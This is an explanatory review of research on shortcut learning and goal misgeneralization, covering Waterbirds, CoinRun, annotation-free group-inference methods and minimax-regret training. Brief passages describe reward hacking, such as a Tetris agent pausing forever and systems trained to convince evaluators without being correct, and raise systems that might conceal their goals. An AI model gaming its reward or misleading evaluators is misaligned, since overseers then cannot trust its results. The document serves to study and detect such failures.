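# Finding unforeseen proxy goals in AI systems: what can be learned from inferring hidden groups without annotations

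## Shortcuts, proxy goals and the problem of not knowing what to look for

A machine-learning model can do well on its training examples for reasons its designers never intended. An image classifier may recognise an animal by the landscape behind it. A game-playing agent may learn to run to the spot where the prize usually lies instead of to the prize. Neither fault shows until the landscape or the prize's location changes. Researchers have developed methods that find the cases where a classifier's unintended rule fails, even when nobody knows the rule beforehand. It is an open question how far these methods carry over to advanced AI systems, which may have learned an unintended goal that nobody has thought of.

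### A classifier and an agent

Much of the work on classifiers uses a task called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a forest). The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

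The bird's appearance is the *intended feature*, the one the designers want the model to use. The background is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not the intended feature. An image of a waterbird in a forest is a *conflict case*, because the shortcut and the intended feature predict different answers.

The *outcome label* is the correct answer, "waterbird" or "landbird", and the *group label* records which group an example belongs to. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines a group as a combination of correct answer and shortcut feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. If nobody had recorded the backgrounds, the 56 waterbirds on land would form a *hidden group*, a set of examples that share an unrecorded property.

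In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. They trained a second agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. It still went to that corner after they moved the cheese.

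Reaching the coin is the *intended goal*. Moving right is a *proxy goal*, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in some new situations. The behaviour at test time was an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for a proxy goal, even though its training feedback was correct. A level with the coin in the middle is a conflict case, like a gull in a forest.

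The Waterbirds training data contains some conflict cases, including 56 waterbirds on land. The CoinRun training levels contained none, a condition known as *complete correlation*, so a method that searches training data for conflict cases would find nothing there.

### From toy games to language models

Langosco and colleagues first called their finding "objective robustness failure". They took its present name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), which extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added examples. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that visited them in that order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe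 the repeated penalties it received.

Another example from Shah and colleagues involved no reinforcement learning. They gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic dialogues, each with exactly two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. All ten examples had fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer".

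Researchers designed most of these early cases to go wrong, so the cases show that goal misgeneralization can happen but give little idea of how often it does. Shah and colleagues said this of their own work. More systematic studies have followed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour, some in one stage and some in two, and then tested them on 276 pairings of objects. The agents' choices were largely predictable, even between objects that training had not ranked. A simple score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairings held back for checking. In agents trained in two stages, preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that were not part of the second stage's goal.

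Language model training has the same problem. Developers commonly show people two responses to the same prompt and train the model towards the one they prefer. Preferred responses may also tend to be longer or to agree more with the user. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified model that this standard training generally puts weight on such incidental features, even when people's preferences track true quality and data is unlimited. This happens when the incidental feature is more common in preferred responses or correlates with the features that make a response good. The proof assumes a model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features and changes only a little in training, but experiments on neural networks and language models showed the same pattern.

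### Why good scores hide the failure

After ordinary training, the Waterbirds classifier of Sagawa and colleagues labelled 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst, a figure called its *worst-group accuracy*. The overall figure barely reflects errors in a small group because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score close to 99%. Accuracy on the training images didn't reveal the problem either, since the model had fitted all of them, including the 56 of waterbirds on land.

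The problem is worse when the proxy and the intended goal are completely correlated. In CoinRun, an agent that heads right and an agent that heads for the coin earn the same reward on every training level. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position. The network used position. The three rules would give the same answers on any new test set drawn in the same way, however large, and which rule is the intended one depends on what people had in mind.

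Perfect labels do not remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label, or it may just as well learn to predict the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and their predictions differ only in cases that would fool the engineer.

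### Standard fixes need a name for the shortcut

Good remedies exist once someone has identified the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the error on the group where it is currently highest. Combined with measures that stop the network from memorising its training images, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training after similar tuning.

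This method needs a group label for every training example, so someone must already suspect that the background is a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues claimed only that it prevents "pre-specified" spurious correlations. The suspicion can be slightly wrong. In a hair-colour task where gender was the shortcut, they replaced the gender labels with labels for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But lipstick still predicts gender fairly well, and someone had to think of using it.

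For agents, the usual remedy is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that in a similar maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training kept producing the proxy goal until the proxy and intended goals conflicted in about 10% of levels. In both settings, the designer has to think of moving the prize. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment, and note that people often fail to do so even for image classification.

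It can be hard to name the proxy goal even after watching the failure. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right, or it might have been heading for the wall that stood beside the coin in every training level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, and it went through and kept going right in all 114 trials. Intuition is also a poor guide to which feature a system will pick up. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to seek a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, favouring colour over shape, whereas agents in Brown and Young's mazes generally favoured shape.

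*Annotation-free* methods try to do without group labels by guessing the hidden groups from the model's errors, internal representations or disagreements with other models. Most still need outcome labels.

### The analogy and where it is loose

The hope of using such methods on goals rests on the following correspondences.

| Classifier | In Waterbirds | Agent | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | One image | Situation | One level |
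| Group | Waterbirds on land | Kind of situation | Levels with the coin away from the right-hand end |
| Outcome label | "Waterbird" | Reward | 10 for touching the coin |
| Shortcut | Background | Proxy goal | Move right |
| Error | Wrong bird | Regret | Reward missed by running past the coin |

Researchers who study goal misgeneralization have already made much of this comparison. Langosco and colleagues noted that goal misgeneralization resembles classifiers' reliance on unreliable features. Shah and colleagues reinterpreted known classifier failures as goal misgeneralization, including a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers in the photographs and a wolf detector that responded to snow.

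The match is still loose. A classifier gives one right or wrong answer per image, while an agent takes many steps and can fail through incompetence or by competently doing something else. Only the second kind of failure is goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues describe as a "strict subset" of generalization failures. When they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they classed this as a failure of capability. An agent that gets stuck scores roughly zero, while the one that followed the anti-expert did much worse than random behaviour would have. A method that collects low-scoring situations will therefore collect both kinds of failure, and someone still has to separate them.

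Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that work on goal misgeneralization is concerned with shortcut *goals* more than with shortcut *behaviour*. An agent that has only learned to press the right-arrow key gets stuck at the first obstacle that calls for a detour, but an agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end can find a way round. "Goal" in this literature mostly describes behaviour, and the definition of Shah and colleagues does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

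The match between *regret* and error in the last row of the table is also imperfect. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets in a situation and the best reward obtainable there. It is a better counterpart to error than low reward is, because some mazes have no solution and any policy would score poorly in them. But computing regret requires an estimate of the best obtainable reward, while computing a classifier's error requires no such estimate.

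### Correct feedback and flawed feedback

A different failure, *reward hacking*, can look much the same from outside. The system gets high reward through a flaw in how the designers measure reward, without doing the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris forever so as not to lose. They classify such cases as shortcut learning, which is fair in a broad sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two failures. It lists the coin agent as an example of goal misgeneralization. As an example of flawed goal specification, it describes an experiment where feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

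In the test that Langosco and colleagues propose, a system that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on that reward, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it once the situation changes. This is probably the most important distinction for anyone who wants to borrow methods from classifiers. When the coin agent runs past the coin, the reward function records a failure, which a method that looks for errors can use. When an evaluator approves a convincing wrong answer, the answer is recorded as a success, so such a method has no recorded error to find.

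Real cases are not always so easy to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The researchers could not tell which of two explanations was right. Training may have contained few harmful requests, so that the model learned to be informative whatever the question. Or the people rating its answers may have preferred informative ones even to harmful questions, in which case the feedback itself was flawed.

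There are three main views on how to use the analogy. One is that a wrong goal will eventually produce poor outcomes in some rare situation, so training should seek out situations of high regret. Another is that training data cannot settle which goal a system has learned, so developers should keep several possible goals under consideration. A third, more modest view is that automatic grouping should flag suspicious cases and leave the decision to human judges. These views differ on whether the unwanted feature has to be easier to learn than the intended one, whether outcome labels can be trusted where the proxy and the intended goal diverge, and whether behaviour still reveals the goal of a system that can conceal it.

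## How hidden groups are inferred from a model's own behaviour

All three views borrow from methods developed for image and text classifiers, mostly from 2020 onwards. In each, researchers first train an ordinary model, the *reference model*, on the task and look at how it behaves on individual training examples. If it has learned the shortcut, it should behave differently on the conflict cases, and that difference can take the place of the missing group labels.

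The Waterbirds training set shows why this is a reasonable hope. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list the number of images in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose the reference model has learned to recognise only the background. It labels every image with a land background "landbird" and every image with a water background "waterbird". It is right about 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. Its 240 errors are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, which are exactly the conflict cases. Comparing the model's labels with the correct ones therefore identifies these cases without anyone having to record the backgrounds or suspect that they matter.

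### Collecting the model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a simple recipe. They train a reference model for a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data) and collect its *error set*, the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data, but count every example in the error set λ times. The second model minimises

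λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on all other examples)

where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the best settings were 60 epochs for the reference model and a λ of 100. With the ideal error set, the 240 conflict cases would then count as 24,000 examples out of 28,555. They would make up 84% of what the second model sees instead of 5%, and a model that relied on the background would be wrong most of the time.

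Real reference models do not follow the background perfectly. Garg and colleagues worked out what this does to the error set. Let ρ be the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the correct answer, and let ε be the rate at which the reference model departs from the shortcut. Then

share of conflict cases in the error set = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

On Waterbirds, ρ is 0.95. If the model goes against the background on 2% of images, it misclassifies about 235 conflict cases and 91 other images, so conflict cases make up 72% of the error set. That share falls to half at 5% and about a third at 10%, because the other images outnumber the conflict cases by 19 to 1. The share is also smaller when conflict cases are rarer. If only one example in a thousand were a conflict case, they would make up less than 5% of the error set at the same 2% rate.

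The formula assumes that these departures are equally common in every group, which was not true of the reference model that Liu and colleagues used. The rates they published imply an error set of about 257 images:

| Group | In the error set (approx.) | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 68 | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 3,498 |

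Fewer than half of the images in the error set are conflict cases, and about half of all conflict cases are not in it. The largest group in the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images.

Removing these extra images from the error set lowered accuracy on the worst group from 86.7% to 80.7%. When the researchers used the true group labels to give extra weight only to the conflict cases, it was 75.9%. Some of the method's success on Waterbirds therefore probably comes from correcting the imbalance between the two kinds of bird. So a high final accuracy does not show that the error set contains only conflict cases, which matters to anyone using the set to discover a shortcut.

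How long the reference model is trained also matters. A large network can memorise its training data, as the fully trained Waterbirds classifier of Sagawa and colleagues did. A reference model that does this makes no training errors, so its error set is empty. Liu and colleagues got good results when they stopped training the reference model after 40 to 60 epochs, and worse results when they stopped much earlier or later.

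*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) avoids the problem by examining the model's mistakes on images it did not train on. It collects images of different classes to which the model gives the same answer, then looks for features in the model's internal representation that these images share and that are enough to produce that answer. Finally, it retrains the last layer of the network so that the model stops relying on those features.

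Liu and colleagues tried updating the error set as the second model improved. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they recomputed the set every 10 epochs, compared with 88.6% when they did so every 50 epochs. They could not fully explain the difference. One plausible reason is that once a model has begun to ignore the background, it no longer makes its errors on the conflict cases, so the new error sets contain less information about the shortcut.

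The recipe also gives every error the same weight, regardless of the model's confidence. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) instead weights each misclassified example by an estimate of the model's uncertainty about it.

### Searching for the split that breaks the rule

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from a rule about what makes a feature trustworthy. A good feature should have the same relation to the correct answer in every part of the data. Formally, for any two parts e₁ and e₂ and any value h of the model's representation Φ(x),

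E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

Here y is the correct answer and E stands for its average. Methods that enforce this rule normally need someone to divide the data into parts beforehand, for example by the hospital that supplied each scan. Creager and colleagues instead take a reference model that may be relying on a shortcut and search for the division of the data in which the model breaks the rule most badly.

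The Waterbirds counts show what such a search should find. Of the 1,241 training images with a water background, 1,057 (85%) show waterbirds. If the data is divided at random, that percentage will be about the same in both parts, and the background will look like a trustworthy feature. If instead one part holds all the images where bird and background match and the other holds the 240 where they conflict, a water background means a waterbird 100% of the time in the first part and never in the second. This is the largest difference any division could produce. Creager and colleagues proved that, for a reference model that uses only the shortcut, the worst division always separates the examples where the shortcut agrees with the correct answer from those where it doesn't.

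They carry out the search by giving each training example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to part e. They then adjust these probabilities to maximise

‖ d/dw [ (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · loss(w · Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) ] ‖, evaluated at w = 1

where N is the number of examples. The number w scales the reference model's outputs up or down, making its predictions more or less confident. The derivative measures how much the loss in one part would change if someone adjusted w slightly. In the part where bird and background match, a background-based model would do better with more confidence, and among the conflict cases it would do better with less. A large derivative is therefore a sign that the model's confidence is wrong for that part of the data.

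The researchers first train a reference model and freeze it. They then search for the probabilities that maximise the expression above, which sorts the training data into two parts. Finally, they train a new model from scratch, treating the two parts as if they were known groups. On Waterbirds, most of the conflict cases ended up in the same part, and the researchers used group DRO to train the new model.

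This method is closer to Just Train Twice than it looks. When the reference model is very confident, a simplified version of the search can amount to separating the model's errors from its correct answers. Creager and colleagues used this version on a large set of online comments, and it divided them into the model's errors and its correct answers. The task was to spot toxic comments, and the shortcut was to rely on mentions of particular demographic groups.

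The result depends heavily on what the reference model has learned. On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one. The researchers suspect this is because networks learn easy features, such as background colour, early in training. In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, they controlled whether colour (the shortcut) or shape better predicted the label. When colour was clearly the better predictor, the reference model relied on it, and the inferred division worked at least as well as one made by hand. When shape was better, ordinary training already gave good results and the method failed.

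### Clustering what the model represents

A model may also process conflict cases differently inside the network, whether or not it gets them wrong. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) looks for hidden groups in these internal differences. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer uses the final list to make a prediction. Images that the network treats as similar get similar lists.

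Sohoni and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, take these final lists for all the training images, and compress them to fewer dimensions. They then cluster the images within each class, so waterbirds are grouped only with other waterbirds. They choose the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well separated the clusters are. They also look for small clusters inside larger ones, because ordinary clustering often missed the rare groups that mattered most. Finally, they train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

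A network's representations should reveal hidden groups for a simple reason. If the network represented waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water in the same way, it would have to make the same predictions about both. If it does much worse on one group, its representations of the two must differ, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the groups should be to separate.

On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster that held at least 91% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up only about 19% of that cluster, compared with 5% of all waterbirds. On CelebA, the hair-colour task in which gender is the shortcut, the rare group is blond men. The best cluster for this group was only about 14% blond men when the researchers used the classifier's own representations, but about 93% when they used those of a large network already trained on other images. Worst-group accuracy after retraining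 rose from 53.7% to 87.3% with the second set of clusters. On the other tasks, the large network's representations gave worse results than the classifier's own.

Clustering also revealed a group that Sohoni and colleagues hadn't specified in advance when they applied it to photographs of skin lesions, which the model had to classify as benign or malignant. Many of the benign lesions were photographed beside a brightly coloured patch, a known shortcut. In 70% of runs, the method split the benign images without patches into two clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The ordinary model did noticeably worse on these harder cases than its overall score suggested. Retraining on the clusters barely improved performance on the harder cases, so the method was more useful here for finding the problem than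 for fixing it.

This is one of the few results that resemble finding an unforeseen proxy goal. In Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers know the shortcut and hide the group labels from the method, so a good score shows that the method can recover a group they already knew about.

### The early results

The table gives the worst-group accuracy that each method achieved on Waterbirds, alongside ordinary training and group DRO with the true group labels.

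| Method | Ordinary training | Inferred groups | True group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (Sohoni and colleagues) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Search for a split (Creager and colleagues) | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |

The 90.7% figure comes from the comparison by Garg and colleagues. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers tuned their models differently. Liu and colleagues used accuracy on the worst group to choose the settings even for ordinary training, which helps explain their higher starting point.

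On CelebA, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for training with true group labels. Across two image tasks and two text tasks, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and training with true group labels, but lowered average accuracy by about four percentage points.

These figures for Just Train Twice depend on some group labels. The training data had none, but Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs and the value of λ using a separate validation set in which every example had a group label. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than their figures for ordinary training. The labelled set could be small, however. On Waterbirds, 119 images were enough to reach 86.9%, though accuracy dropped to 76.0% with half that number.

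Sohoni and colleagues used no group labels, even for tuning. They chose the version of their model with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. This is an imperfect substitute for accuracy on the true worst group, but it can signal a problem. The ordinary Waterbirds model, for example, was 97.3% accurate overall, but 76.8% accurate on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the true worst group.

The make-up of the validation set also affects results, even when it has no group labels. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each kind appear on the "wrong" background, so conflict cases are ten times as common as in training. Sohoni and colleagues normally weighted the validation images to match the training data. Without this weighting, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%.

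### The methods of 2026

Newer methods have narrowed the gap considerably. Garg and colleagues build the inferred groups into the network. They train a classifier on Waterbirds for one epoch, then divide each class into an "easy" branch for the images the classifier got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. Each branch gets its own output, and repeating the division makes a deeper tree. A new image goes to the branch whose output responds most strongly, so the prediction also shows which group the network assigned the image to.

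The hard landbird branch captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch captured 74.4% of waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, without group labels in either the training or the validation data. Garg and colleagues chose settings using the lowest accuracy among the inferred groups. This measure correlated closely with true worst-group accuracy on both tasks (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.92). It was much less reliable (0.43) on a handwritten-digit task, where the first classifier already did well on the rare group and so made few informative errors.

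Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, report higher scores with more supervision. They average the model's representations of the training images in each class. An image's margin is its similarity to its own class's average minus its similarity to the other class's average. A gull in a forest should have a low margin, because the forest makes it resemble a landbird. They split the data at the median margin and train the model to behave consistently across both halves. Then they freeze most of the network and refit its last layer on validation data with group labels.

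Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on the toxic-comments task, where the best earlier method in Wang and colleagues' comparison had reached 72.2%. But the inferred groups seem to have contributed little to the Waterbirds result. In controlled runs, the researchers compared four versions of the first stage, including one without consistency training. Before they refitted the last layer, the versions differed by 12.2 percentage points. Afterwards, all four scored between 90.3% and 91.6%. An older method that only refits the last layer of an ordinary model in this way scores 92.9%.

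Their split is also less sharp in the training data than one of their results suggests. They report that conflict cases made up 68% of the low-margin part and 1% of the high-margin part, but these percentages must be for the test images, half of which are conflict cases. In the training data, a split at the median puts about 2,400 images in the lower half, and at most 240 of them (10%) can be conflict cases.

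Other methods do well without any group labels. Garg and colleagues list a 2024 method that clusters maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, which reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a method based on disagreement between two networks reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. On these two tasks, methods that infer groups now come close to those that use true group labels. Small differences between scores mean little, because most comparison tables copy scores from earlier papers with different set-ups, and the copied scores sometimes differ. For example, Garg and colleagues list 87.3% on Waterbirds for the method of Creager and colleagues, whose own paper gives 78.7%.

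### What the methods take for granted

All the methods in the table below need outcome labels. An error is a mismatch between the model's answer and the label, so a wrong label can make a correct answer look like an error. Clustering also needs labels because it works within each class.

These methods also need some conflict cases in the training data, which the CoinRun levels lacked. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them for one kind of shortcut. Starting from a model already trained on images and text, it kept worst-group accuracy above 90% on a version of Waterbirds without any conflict cases. But the method is designed to make the model ignore backgrounds, so someone must already have identified the background as the shortcut.

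The other assumptions vary from method to method:

| Method | What the reference model must do | Group labels in validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | Get conflict cases wrong before it memorises them | For tuning |
| Search for a split (Creager and colleagues) | Rely on the shortcut for its predictions | For tuning |
| Clustering (Sohoni and colleagues) | Represent conflict cases differently from the rest of their class | None |
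| Tree of easy and hard branches (Garg and colleagues) | Get conflict cases wrong early in training | None |
| Split by margin (Wang and colleagues) | Represent conflict cases as less typical of their class | For refitting the last layer and choosing a model |

The middle column lists versions of one assumption, that the reference model relies on the shortcut enough for its behaviour to reveal the conflict cases. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because group inference can provably fail without one.

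Group labels for validation remain common. In autumn 2026, *SAGE* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still put methods that use them in a separate category in their comparisons. Labelling a validation set costs much less than labelling a whole training set, but Liu and colleagues point out that whoever writes the labels must already know which shortcut to look for.

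## The view that poor outcomes in rare situations will expose a wrong goal

An agent that trains in a simulator doesn't depend on a fixed set of examples. The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, and adding another would take a new photograph, but a program can generate a new maze in a fraction of a second. Designers can therefore search for situations where the agent does badly. If the agent has learned a proxy goal, these should include the conflict cases, because pursuing the proxy there reduces its reward.

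Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They don't assume that anyone knows the proxy goal or which situations are conflict cases, but they do assume that the agent can train in conflict cases once the search has found them, and that the reward is correct there.

### Two training objectives

Let V(π, θ) be the average reward that a policy π (the agent's rule for choosing actions) earns in a situation θ, such as one maze. The policy's regret in that situation is then

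regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. If it runs to an empty corner when it could have reached the cheese elsewhere, its regret is 1. If the cheese is in the corner, or if walls make the cheese unreachable, its regret is 0.

Ordinary training aims at *maximum expected value*. The designers fix a mix of training situations, Λ, and look for the policy with the highest average reward:

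max over π of the average V(π, θ), with θ drawn from Λ

Under *minimax expected regret*, the mix is not fixed. The aim is a policy whose average regret stays as low as possible even under the mix that is worst for it:

min over π of max over Λ of the average regret(π, θ), with θ drawn from Λ

In practice, a program called an *adversary* selects training situations where the agent's regret is high. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of training to help agents cope with unfamiliar environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that it should also correct agents' goals. As long as the mouse prefers the corner to the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse keeps losing reward until it learns to go to the cheese.

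### Why a proxy can survive ordinary training

No training run finds exactly the best policy. Let the slack ε be how far a policy's average reward can fall below the best possible average and still count as good enough. Let α be the share of conflict cases in training, and let rewards run from 0 to 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in their Theorem 1 that if α is no larger than ε, some policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly and still comes within ε of the best training score. The policy they construct pursues the proxy everywhere. Outside the conflict cases it loses nothing, because the best way to pursue the proxy there is also a best way to pursue the intended goal. It loses at most 1 in each conflict case, so its average loss is at most α, which is no larger than ε. If a share β of situations after deployment are conflict cases, and the policy loses more than C in each of them, its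 average loss is then more than β × C.

Suppose α = 1%, so the cheese is outside the corner in 100 of 10,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0.99, not counting any cheese it meets on the way, and a mouse that seeks the cheese scores 1. With a slack of 0.01, training may produce either mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the corner-seeking mouse scores 0. If 10% of the training mazes had been conflict cases, that mouse would have scored only 0.90 in training, well outside the slack.

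Theorem 2 shows that, under minimax expected regret, any policy within ε of the optimum also comes within ε of the best possible score on every mix of situations, however rare the conflict cases were at the start. A policy that can see the whole situation could in principle do the best thing in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix, so its regret is also at most ε on any mix it meets after deployment. In the example, the adversary would drop the 9,900 ordinary mazes and use only the other 100, where the corner-seeking mouse's regret would be 1, a hundred times the slack.

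Theorem 1 shows that a proxy can survive, but which policy training finds also depends on what the network learns most easily. Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mix. If the regret of the mix it chooses is up to δ below the highest possible, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. An adversary that never found any of the 100 mazes would fall short by 1, making the guarantee worthless.

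### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two objectives in three small maze worlds, modelled on earlier ones by Langosco and colleagues.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
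| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the trained agents on conflict cases. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the mix. The two adversarial methods each kept a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent only on those:

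- **Level replay** draws new levels from the same mix as ordinary training, and keeps those with the highest regret.
- **Level editing** does the same, but also makes altered copies of levels the agent has trained on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

Both methods need an estimate of the best obtainable reward. The researchers tried a practical estimate (the highest reward the agent has earned in that level) and an exact one computed with a path-finding algorithm. Computing the exact figure is feasible only because the worlds are tiny, and even then, Keys and Chests requires comparing 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect keys and chests.

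Ordinary training needed about 10% conflict cases to avoid the proxy goal in Keys and Chests, as it did in Cheese in the Corner, but only about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In the cheese worlds, the agents that scored badly still reached the corner or the dish, so their low scores came from a wrong goal, not a lack of skill. With 1% conflict cases in Cheese in the Corner, every combination of adversarial method and regret estimate produced the intended goal. Level editing with exact regret produced the intended goal in all three worlds at every α above zero.

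The lowest of these values is one conflict case in 100,000 levels. The published settings imply that a run in either cheese world draws about 1.6 million new levels, so only about 16 would be conflict cases at that rate. Level editing can use so few because it keeps them and fills the buffer with altered copies.

Longer ordinary training was only a partial substitute for the adversarial methods. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% conflict cases, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1 if longer training reduces the slack. When conflict cases were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. The adversarial methods took about twice as long per run because they also play through levels to estimate regret.

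The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where level editing with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, but when the maze contains only three, it is much less likely to open them quickly by luck. The highest reward it has earned there is then well below the best obtainable, so the estimate understates its regret. The adversary did not favour conflict cases, and copying levels seems to have worsened the result by multiplying the wrong ones.

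The researchers also tried an adversary that selected levels only for low reward. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes that ended up in this adversary's buffer, compared with about 18% of the usual training levels. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. The method therefore has to subtract the agent's reward from the best obtainable reward, which is also the hardest step to carry out.

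### How the adversary compares with an error set

The buffer of high-regret levels works much like the error set in Just Train Twice. Both use the model's own failures to find likely conflict cases, and both depend on a trustworthy outcome label or reward.

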